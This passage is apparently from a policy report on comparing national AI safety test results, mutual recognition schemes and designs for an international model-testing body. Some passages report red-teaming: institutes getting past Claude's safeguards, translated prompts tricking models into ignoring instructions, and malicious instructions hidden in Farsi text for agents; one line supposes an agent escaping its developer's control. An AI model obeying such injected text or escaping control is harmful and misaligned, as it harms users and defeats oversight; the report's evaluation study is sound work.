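Test results can help officials decide what to repair first. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI and the NCSC have published joint guidance on preparing cyber defences. The NCSC also issued a warning the day after the Zero Energy results. The imaginary country's 30 testers could arrange something similar before they run their first test. They might agree with the national cybersecurity agency that if an open-weight model breaks into the copy of the hospital network, the agency will get the details the same day and every hospital will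 get instructions within a week. The health ministry would need to set aside money for the repairs, since many hospitals couldn't pay for them at short notice.

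## Do national testers get the same results, and could one country accept another's?

In autumn 2024, American, British and Singaporean government testers gave the same model the same set of school maths problems. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in the Singaporean one. The three teams shared their code, read the model's answers together and found that they had set different limits on how much the model could write, and that their software picked out the final answer in different ways. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

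A ministry that relies on a foreign institute's results needs to know how common such discrepancies are. National institutes have run several joint tests that help answer this. The models they tested are now obsolete, so the scores matter less than the reasons they differed.

| Results published | Testers | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama-3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
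| November and December 2024 | US and UK | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both before release | Hacking, biology and software tasks; safeguards for Claude only |
| February and June 2025 | Nine institutes, led by Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Nine institutes, led by Singapore and the UK | Several unnamed models working as agents | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |

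### Prompts and settings

The maths scores differed because of a technical problem that the teams could fix. The reading scores were harder to reconcile. The reading test included questions that the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The other two teams used basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples.

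None of the teams had made a mistake. The American method is better for measuring what a model can do at its best, and the British one is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see. But if a law had set a threshold of 80, the American result would have been above it and the British result below it.

In the 2025 hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office agreed on common settings and then changed them one at a time. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the changes made little difference. When the testers took away one of the agents' tools, the agents usually found a workaround. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. The choice of test mattered far more. One model solved about two-thirds of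 the tasks in one public set and about a tenth in another.

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, lowered one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's, probably because the second model had additional settings that ruled out unlikely words. Two laboratories could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 and still have tested under different conditions. The report's list of key findings contradicts its analysis and names the wrong model as the sensitive one, which would have misled a ministry that read only the summary.

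Agreed test settings can also go out of date. Extra computing barely helped the models of 2025, but UK AISI's estimates of what newer models could do changed when it raised its computing limits in 2026.

### Same subject, different tasks

When the British and American institutes tested models before release in late 2024, they ran what NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls "separate but complementary" tests. To test hacking, the Americans used 40 public challenges. The British used 47, 32 of them private, and published the results for the apprentice-level challenges. Each institute compared the new model with several older ones. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives the results of the second round, a month later.

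| Hacking tasks solved | American tests | British tests |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% | 36% |
| Best comparison model, November | 35% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 36% |
| Best comparison model, December | 35% | 46% |

o1 looked like a clear advance in hacking on the American test but a step back on the British one. The differences are small, since ten percentage points on the American test is only four tasks, and NIST warned that smaller gaps might be within the margin of error. The two sets of tasks also covered different skills. For instance, the Americans found o1 unusually good at cryptography problems, and a set with fewer of those would have made it look weaker.

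The institutes' own scores also seem to have shifted between the two rounds. No model solved more than 36% of the British apprentice tasks in November, but one of the same models solved 46% in December. On an American test of how well a model could improve other AI models, Claude scored 57% in November, but none of the comparison models, including Claude, scored above 49% in December. The testers had changed their agents' prompts and added ways to recover from errors because o1 had trouble using tools. These changes may explain part of the shift. An institute would struggle to reproduce another country's scores if it couldn't reproduce its own a month later.

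Running different tests does have advantages. Both institutes got around Claude's safeguards with partly different attacks, which is stronger evidence of weakness than two runs of the same attack would have been. The American institute could also call on experts from the NSA for hacking and from the National Institutes of Health for biology. But the British institute didn't publish its biology results, so outsiders couldn't check whether the two countries agreed on biology, where a mistake could be most dangerous.

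### Languages and graders

In the multilingual exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crimes, privacy and copyright, along with attempts to trick the models into ignoring their instructions. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin. Another language model graded the answers, and then people who knew each language did too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that the people and the automated grader disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin.

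These disagreements could change a country's conclusions. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the automated grader marked 41 as unacceptable, while the human reviewers marked 81. A laboratory that relied on the automated grader would have reported about half as many failures. The grader often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. It also accepted an answer that the human reviewers judged unacceptable, in which a user had a named person's hair and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and only then mentioned legal and ethical issues.

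The human reviewers weren't a perfect standard either. South Korea's institute found that its reviewers often disagreed, and that one reviewer graded the same answer differently the second time. Japan's reviewers could see the automated grade while they worked, which may have influenced them.

Two countries can grade the same answer differently and both be right. Canada's institute, which checked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* didn't test anything under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright expired there in 2016. Countries could find it even harder to agree on answers to questions about protests, gambling or abortion.

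Agents were harder to grade than chatbots. In the fraud and data leak tests, one automated grader disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and another in 23% to 41%. Institutes could also report the same results differently. In Seah and colleagues' report, a section by Canada's institute gives one model's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while a section by France's institute gives it as 60%.

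A good safety score in another language can also reflect incompetence. One agent leaked less sensitive information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers found that it often failed to operate its tools in Farsi, and suspected that it was also worse at following malicious instructions hidden in Farsi text. They expected such agents to become less safe in Farsi as the agents got better at the language. A country that accepted the score without this explanation might think its citizens were well protected.

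### Faults in the test itself

In one of the 2025 hacking tasks, the instructions called for a file named "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". This mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent needed an online file that the testers could open in an ordinary browser but the agent couldn't reach from its test environment.

The testers searched the transcripts for signs of such faults and found them in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The faults didn't cause all of these failures, because the agents could often have solved the tasks another way. But if every institute had used the same faulty tasks, their scores might have agreed closely and all been too low. Agreement between institutes is therefore good evidence of accuracy only if somebody has also read the transcripts.

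### The International Network and its guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ran the 2024 pilot and the multilingual and agent exercises. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The United States helped run the pilot but isn't listed among the participants in the two 2025 exercises, although the hacking tests used some of its software.

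In December 2025 the Network dropped "Safety Institutes" from its name at a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members cooperate but also represent their governments. In NIST (2026), the American institute promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network as well as for good measurement.

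By February 2026, the members had agreed on several principles, such as stating a test's purpose in advance, reporting uncertainty, and considering different languages and cultures. They had not agreed on how much information to share or how flexible a standard report template should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). Much of it addresses problems that arose in the joint tests. When comparing models, laboratories should always grade answers by the same criteria, but they may vary the prompts between models to measure each one's best performance. They should check automated graders against people, and keep full records of the model version, the company hosting it, the settings and the answers.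 They should also start with small trial runs and compare the results with published scores, which might have revealed Singapore's problem with the maths test sooner.

The guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for experiments and keeping the rest for the reported score, to avoid tuning a model on the final test. This split is only a starting point, and the Network acknowledges that the absolute number of questions matters more. A laboratory with 200 questions would have 40 to 60 left for the reported score, which gives a margin of error of 12 to 15 points for a model that scores 60%. Two laboratories that divided the questions differently would be reporting scores on different tests, so countries that wanted comparable results would also have to agree on the division.

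The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of ability, that use existing questions. It doesn't explain how to interpret the results. It also doesn't cover agents in any depth, attacks on safeguards, uplift trials, or how likely a model is to misbehave when it has the chance. These are the tests that matter most for dangerous abilities, so the Network has agreed on the easier part first. This order is sensible. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the intended readers as outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, and many of them will begin with automated tests. AISI says the members plan to work on agents next.

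The guidance is also voluntary. It tells laboratories what they "should" do, but nobody checks whether they do it.

### What does mutual recognition require?

*Mutual recognition* is an agreement by which one country accepts test results or certificates issued in another. It saves companies from repeating the same test in every market, and it lets small countries benefit from laboratories they couldn't afford. EU countries already accept certificates from one another's notified bodies, but they share a law and a court that can settle disputes. Countries without these need some other reason to trust each other's results.

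Countries that accept one another's test results need a common standard, so that "passed" means the same thing everywhere. They need some assurance that each laboratory is competent, usually through accreditation. They also have to check one another's work, because a government may be reluctant to discipline its own laboratories. And a country must be able to stop accepting results when it no longer trusts their source.

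Aviation shows why the last condition matters. European authorities had generally relied on American certification of Boeing's aircraft. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigations found serious weaknesses in the American process. Europe's regulator carried out its own review and let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, two months after the Americans had. It could do this because it had kept enough engineers to judge the design itself.

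### How countries recognise security certificates

The closest precedent for AI is probably the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, members accept one another's certificates. CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?* lists 28 countries, including the United States, India and most of the International Network's members, but not China.

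Suppose a South Korean company wants to sell a firewall to a German ministry. It chooses an approved laboratory in South Korea, which examines the design documents, tests the product and looks for weaknesses. A South Korean government body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate, which covers one version of the firewall. Germany then accepts the certificate without repeating the tests. Before a country's certificates are accepted abroad, experts from other member countries observe its certification body at work, and they check it again periodically.

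Not every member has to run laboratories. Some countries accept other members' certificates but issue none, and Britain joined them in 2019 when it closed its own certification scheme. This kind of membership might appeal to a country without a leading AI developer.

The arrangement is much narrower than the list of members suggests. The standard has seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which describe how thoroughly a laboratory has examined a product. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean the product has more security features. Under the original arrangement, members accepted certificates up to EAL4. In 2012 the arrangement's management committee proposed a limit of EAL2 unless the countries had also agreed on detailed requirements for that type of product. These shared requirements were supposed to make results more repeatable and comparable. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement*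 records that all members supported the idea of shared requirements, but two objected to the lower limit.

BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains that the limit became part of the new arrangement in September 2014. If the South Korean firewall has an EAL4 certificate but there are no shared requirements for it, Germany has to recognise the certificate only up to EAL2. If the ministry wants a higher level, the company may need another assessment. Some European countries accept higher levels from one another, particularly for smart cards, on which their laboratories have worked together for years.

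Members can also refuse to accept a certificate if the product will protect classified information. Even close allies are unwilling to depend entirely on each other's laboratories to test their most sensitive systems.

This suggests that an AI arrangement would cover routine tests long before it covered the most dangerous abilities. Deeper security assessments depend more on the skill of the person looking for weaknesses, as do attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Frontier models also raise national security concerns that most firewalls don't. Common Criteria assessments often take many months, and companies already complain about the wait for products that change much more slowly than AI models.

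### Could accreditation show that a laboratory is competent?

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories, whether they measure lead in drinking water or test kettles. To be accredited, a laboratory has to show that it is impartial, that its staff are competent, that its methods work, and that it knows how uncertain its results are. The national bodies that grant accreditation inspect one another under a worldwide arrangement, and they can suspend a laboratory that no longer meets the requirements.

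Accreditation applies to particular tests. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in water isn't automatically accredited to measure pesticides. An AI testing laboratory could probably be accredited to run a fixed set of questions with fixed settings, because an assessor could check each step. An instruction like "find out whether this model can hack into a hospital" is too open-ended to accredit. The laboratory would first need to write down how its staff choose tasks, how long they spend on elicitation, and when they give up.

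Laboratories also need to show that their results agree with other laboratories' results. Organisers typically send each laboratory a portion of the same sample and calculate a score:

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) / allowed spread

A z score above 3 or below −3 usually means that something has gone wrong. If the organisers of the 2024 maths test had used the average of the British and American scores, 95.6%, as the reference value and allowed a spread of one point, Singapore's first result would have had a z score of −5.7, low enough to reveal the problem. Its corrected result would have had a z score of 0.6.

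It works less well for the reading test. With the average of all three scores as the reference and the same spread, the American result would have a z of 4.9 and the British −4.5, so both laboratories would fail. But the Americans got the highest score because they put more effort into their prompts, and if the purpose was to find the model's full ability, theirs was the best measurement. An outlying result from a water laboratory is probably wrong, but an AI laboratory that gets an unusually high score without cheating may be better at elicitation. Organisers would therefore have to compare the other laboratories with the highest valid score instead of the average.

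The Network's joint exercises could become regular comparisons of this kind. A coordinator could send every member the same open-weight model and a secret set of tasks, collect each member's results before it saw the others', and publish how far apart they were. The 2024 pilot did some of this for three countries. In the later exercises, one or a few institutes ran most of the tests and the others mainly translated and graded, so we know much less about whether ten institutes working separately would agree.

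### Does ISO/IEC 42001 help?

Customers in many countries already recognise certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. To get one, a company must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check its own work and correct problems.

Suppose a developer's written procedure requires a hacking test before every release. The certifier can check that the company ran the test, recorded the result and sent it to the right manager. It doesn't have to repeat the test or decide whether the result was acceptable.

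An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can still make another country's test results more useful, because a company with good records is more likely to know exactly which version the testers had and to tell them when it changes. But the certificate covers the developer's management, ISO/IEC 17025 covers the laboratory's competence, and neither assesses the model itself. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the easiest to recognise abroad because it provides the least information about the model, which also makes it a poor substitute for testing.

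### What could one country accept from another today?

| Condition | Security products | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Common standard | One standard, with detailed requirements for some types of product | Voluntary guidance for automated tests; no shared pass marks |
| Competent laboratories | Accredited or approved, under government supervision | Government institutes without outside accreditation |
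| Checks by other members | Experts observe one another's certification bodies | Joint exercises, but no formal assessment |
| Withdrawing trust | Members can stop recognising a body's certificates | No formal recognition to withdraw |

AI testing doesn't meet the conditions for recognising certificates, and few countries issue any for frontier models. Supporters of early recognition can answer that waiting for perfect standards also causes problems. If ten countries each wanted three weeks with a model before release, its developer would have to either delay the release for months or give ten groups access at once, which would increase the risk of theft. The developer would probably choose a few large countries and ignore the rest.

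Early recognition could also lower standards. Companies seeking a security certificate can often choose which country's laboratory to use, and an AI developer with the same choice would have reason to pick the least demanding one. A mistake by one laboratory would then affect every country that accepted its result. A government institute might also be reluctant to fail a model made by its country's most valuable company.

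Countries could start by sharing evidence while making their own decisions. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have done this with chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory in one country follows the agreed test methods and quality rules, the others must accept its data, but each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. For AI, the equivalent would be to agree that every test report includes the model version, settings, computing limits, transcripts and uncertainty. India or Kenya could then reach a different conclusion from Britain without repeating the tests.

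Accepting another country's results would be easiest for automated tests of open-weight models, because any member can download the model and repeat a random tenth of the questions to check the first laboratory's results. Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes studied jointly in July 2026, is an open-weight model. Results about safeguards would need extra tests in the receiving country's languages and a check against its laws.

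Pre-release tests of closed models are the hardest to share. Only institutes that the developer invites can run them, and even Britain briefly lost its access in September 2026 at Washington's request. The most sensitive results may also depend on secret intelligence that the institutes can't pass on. Other countries can't repeat the tests before launch, and afterwards they can usually test only the version with its filters on, so they would have to trust the institute that did the testing.

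## Could an international body test models?

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier AI. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region could get evaluations they trusted. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring countries together when a model's abilities crossed a threshold.

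The leaders didn't specify who would run the tests. An institution that enables verification could be a laboratory with its own testers, or a small office that checks whether governments are doing the testing.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed signatories from 20 countries on 21 September, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. A day later there were 21. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Most leading developers are in those six countries, so the governments asking for the institution could not supply most of the models it would examine.

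### The United Nations

The day after the statement, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI said laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went further and asked for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). The council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

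Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members summarise existing research and don't test models, and their mandate excludes military AI. The United States voted against appointing them.

The General Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes the meeting as the first gathering of all UN members specifically to discuss AI governance. The next meeting is due in New York in 2027. Small countries can present their views in the dialogue and get a common set of facts from the panel, but neither body can ask a company for a model.

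### Britain's G20 plan

All six countries missing from the September statement belong to the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to use the presidency to act as an honest broker for a global AI agreement. Stan (2026) noted in *'Rise to this moment'* that President Trump rejects global AI rules.

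Burnham gave more details on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls the hoped-for agreement the "Manchester Compact" and lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

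The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office, told Parliament that the full priorities for Britain's G20 presidency would follow the summit. In October, the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described a more modest role, which was to help industry develop good practice that might later become formal standards, without seeking to impose requirements.

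The government is putting this agreement ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham will therefore ask other countries for commitments that Britain hasn't yet written into its own law.

France was the first to produce a text, a declaration that nine governments signed in Paris on 9 November. The signatories included Britain, France and Japan, none of which had signed the September statement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed, but Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers did not. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluation and a standard format for publishing non-sensitive findings. They also recognised that the International Network, the group of national testing institutes,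 could help make results comparable.

The Paris text is weaker than the September one on testing before release. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The text became slightly stronger within about a day of its launch. An earlier version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), called for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the later one added verification.

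Governments have made similar promises before. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and compatible testing, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. Their institutes have since made progress on methods but still have no common pass mark.

### China's proposals

China has supported an international AI body for longer than most of the September signatories have. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for testing based on levels of risk and supported discussion of a new institution within the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters.

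The Chinese plans emphasize sharing technology and helping developing countries, which many governments want more urgently than tests of models' hacking ability. They also oppose exclusive groups of countries, which could include a testing network of allies. They don't set out any procedure for foreigners to test a Chinese company's unreleased models.

After the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, China and the United States both signed a statement by 86 countries calling for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI. The statement contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. By 10 November, neither China nor the United States had joined the Paris Declaration.

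### Four possible designs

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model in May that might be unusually good at hacking. An international arrangement could examine it in several ways.

With a shared test bank, national institutes would contribute tests and borrow one another's. Britain might supply a simulated company network and Singapore a set of questions in Asian languages. Any institute that could get the model in April would run whichever tests it needed, and its own government would decide what to do. This is closest to what the International Network does now.

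A network of lead testers would divide the work by type of risk. Britain might lead on hacking, the United States on nuclear weapons, and another member on biology. The developer would deal with three or four institutes instead of ten, and the other countries would accept the lead testers' findings or at least use them as evidence. Britain and Canada have taken a small step in this direction. Their agreement of October 2026 covers coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

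A central laboratory would employ its own testers from many countries. It would hold the tests, run them on the American model and report to all its members. It would need the developer's consent, unless the United States had signed a treaty obliging its companies to cooperate.

An international body could also leave testing to American officials and audit their oversight. It would check whether the United States had a competent regulator, required suitable tests and could stop a dangerous release.

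| Design | Who holds the tests | Who sees the model | Who acts on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test bank | National institutes, which lend tests to one another | Any institute that can get access | Each government |
| Lead testers | One or two institutes for each risk | The leads | Each government, using the leads' findings |
| Central laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory's international staff | Member governments, unless a treaty gives the body powers of its own |
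| Audit of states | Each country's regulator | The regulator in the developer's country | That regulator; other countries can penalise a state that fails its audit |

### How would a body audit states?

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed *jurisdictional certification* in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Countries would agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI. A new International AI Organization would then certify countries that enforced them, instead of companies or models.

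Members would change their laws to ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting specialised AI chips and other inputs to that country. A government might therefore adopt the standards to protect its exporters, even if it cared little about AI safety.

The proposal was partly modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets safety standards and audits national regulators but doesn't certify aircraft or airlines. In January 2015 its auditors found serious problems in how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea then stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. In June ICAO published a formal safety warning about Thailand, and in December the United States barred Thai airlines from starting new services there. Thai officials re-examined the airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning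 in October 2017.

ICAO couldn't ground Thai aircraft itself, but its audit worked because other governments controlled permission to fly to their airports, which Thailand wanted.

The same pressure would be harder to apply to AI. A customs officer can see which airline owns an aircraft but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a gearbox. Members could more easily block online AI services and chip exports, since relatively few companies supply either. But a ban on American models would hurt the countries that imposed it, because their hospitals and businesses rely on those models, while Japan had no comparable dependence on Thailand.

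An audit can also miss a regulator's mistakes. Years of ICAO audits did not stop American officials from approving the Boeing 737 MAX. Auditors can confirm that a regulator has qualified staff, legal powers and sensible procedures, but they would have to repeat much of its work to learn whether it had judged a particular aircraft or AI model correctly. And they need agreed requirements to audit against, which aviation has in detail and frontier AI mostly lacks.

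### What does verification demand?

An audited country might lie about what its developers are doing. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) face a similar problem with nuclear material. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that don't have nuclear weapons must declare what nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, and install cameras that record what happens between visits. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. If the plutonium is in a form that a country could quickly use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss within about a month.

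Inspectors can't check everything, so they take samples. If a country has declared N items and tampered with d of them, the number that inspectors must check to have a 90% chance of finding at least one is approximately:

n ≈ N × (1 − 0.1^(1/d))

Suppose a treaty forbids a certain kind of training, and a country that has declared 200 large computer clusters secretly uses five of them for it. Inspectors choosing clusters at random would have to check about 74 to have a 90% chance of including at least one of the five. If the country needed only one cluster for the training, they would have to check 180. Cheating therefore becomes much harder to detect when developers can train a dangerous model on fewer machines.

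The formula also assumes that the country has declared every cluster and that an inspector who checks the right one will recognise the forbidden training. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from them, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. In response, the agency introduced an Additional Protocol in 1997, which lets inspectors demand much more information and visit places the country hasn't declared. It now applies in more than 140 countries.

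Finding a violation doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of North Korean samples contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. North Korea then refused to let inspectors into two more sites. The agency reported the country to the Security Council in 1993, but North Korea went on to test a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Model weights are harder to control than plutonium, because anyone with access can copy them onto a few disks and an inspector would find nothing missing. Chips are easier to track. The most advanced ones come from a small number of factories, and large clusters use so much electricity that a country would struggle to hide them. Inspectors could count the chips and compare records of their use with the declared training runs. They could also check that a company was running the same model that testers had examined by comparing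 the digital fingerprints of the two.

The nuclear treaty has another weakness that would matter more for AI. The five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. Under a similar AI treaty, the countries with the most dangerous models would be exempt from mandatory inspections.

### Secret tests and valuable weights

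Model weights could be stolen if a developer sends them to an international laboratory, and secret test questions could leak to developers once a tester shares them. The repository promised in Paris would be public, so it could hold methods and software but not secret questions.

A restricted bank would be safer, but each additional copy increases the risk of a leak. If ten institutes held the same questions and each had a 3% chance of leaking them in a year, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one leak. With two institutes, the chance would be about 6%.

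One solution is to leave the weights where they are and send the testers to the developer, as with embedded evaluators. Another comes from nuclear disarmament. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing the weapons' design. The detector sat behind an *information barrier*, which let inspectors see only whether the plutonium met agreed criteria. An AI equivalent would be a sealed computer that received encrypted weights from the developer and encrypted questions from the tester, and revealed only an agreed set of scores.

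Testing a model on a sealed computer would work better for a fixed list of questions than for a hacking test, because the computer would hide the transcripts that testers need to find faults in the test and improve elicitation.

An audit of states largely avoids this obstacle because no foreigner has to see the weights or the test questions. Lead testers can manage it if they work on the developer's own servers and share each secret test with only one other institute. The central laboratory handles it worst, since one break-in could expose the tests for every risk and perhaps several companies' weights.

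### Findings that a government wants to keep

A test can produce a dangerous secret even if the questions and the weights are secure. Suppose British testers discover that the American model can take over a type of router used in government offices around the world. If they tell every member of the network, one of them may attack the routers before anyone can repair them. If they tell only the US government, its intelligence agencies may want to use the flaw. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them for intelligence work.

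Members of a network could share warnings without sharing the technique. They might agree in advance that "level 3" means a model can break into a defended company network without human help. A lead tester that found a model had reached level 3 would have to inform the others within a day, but could withhold the details until the manufacturer had a fix. Governments already accept a similar duty for disease under the International Health Regulations, which require a country to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak could become an international emergency.

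A country can delay such an assessment if the answer would be embarrassing, and a lead tester's government could do the same. A second tester for each risk would make this harder. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends samples from investigations to at least two laboratories that must pass regular proficiency tests. Two close allies might still agree to keep quiet, so the second tester should preferably come from a country with different interests.

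International staff at a central laboratory might share findings more fairly, but for that reason a government would be reluctant to send its most powerful models there. The shared bank avoids this problem by letting each country keep its own results, but other countries may then never be warned about what it finds. An audit body would have the narrower job of checking that a country had a procedure for warning others, though it would struggle to prove that officials had concealed a finding.

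### Rivalry between the United States and China

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States would be even less willing to give Chinese scientists access to its best unreleased models, and China would presumably refuse American scientists equivalent access. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain's G20 plan needs both countries' support.

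Britain may also find it hard to persuade Beijing that it is neutral. In the same week that Burnham offered to broker an agreement, the prime minister announced plans for an AI defence partnership with the United States.

Supporters of an international body can answer that countries more hostile to each other have allowed inspections. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. Neither side had to trust the other, because each could count missiles and warheads for itself. But the inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

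The two governments also share some interests. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control could attack computers in either country, and neither government wants terrorists to build a biological weapon. They could begin by testing open-weight models, since each country can already download the other's. If American and Chinese testers ran the same public tests on the same model and compared their methods, they would learn how far they could rely on each other's results without revealing anything important.

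This rivalry therefore threatens the public part of a shared test bank least. A network of lead testers could work among American allies, especially since the G7 has discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Such a network would probably leave China out, and China might then build a rival one around its own organisation.

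A central laboratory that tests unreleased models from the United States and China seems infeasible for now. Audits are more plausible, because both countries belong to ICAO and accept its audits. Both would be much less likely to accept the trade penalties in the jurisdictional certification proposal, and without those penalties a failed audit might have few consequences.

### Fast releases

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work in July 1957. ICAO's founding treaty dates from 1944, but the organisation didn't introduce compulsory audits of regulators until 1999. An AI treaty signed after a similar delay could contain thresholds for models no longer in use.

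Governments have sometimes moved faster by expanding an existing body. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 turned a forum of central banks and finance ministries into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks and reviews its members' policies. This didn't require a treaty. Britain could propose a similar expansion of the International Network, with a permanent office and a budget, but the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the proposal.

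Testing would also have to keep up with new releases. If eight developers each released a major model every two months, a laboratory would face 48 models a year. A hacking team that spent three weeks on each model could test about 15 in a 46-week working year, so the laboratory would need at least four teams to test them all. A lead institute would have the same problem, so both would have to use quick tests to choose the few models that needed a full examination.

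Microsoft wants governments to require testing of frontier models before release, and its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) also recommends aligning that testing between countries. A single set of tests accepted everywhere would save large developers money, but it would also let hospitals get new models sooner.

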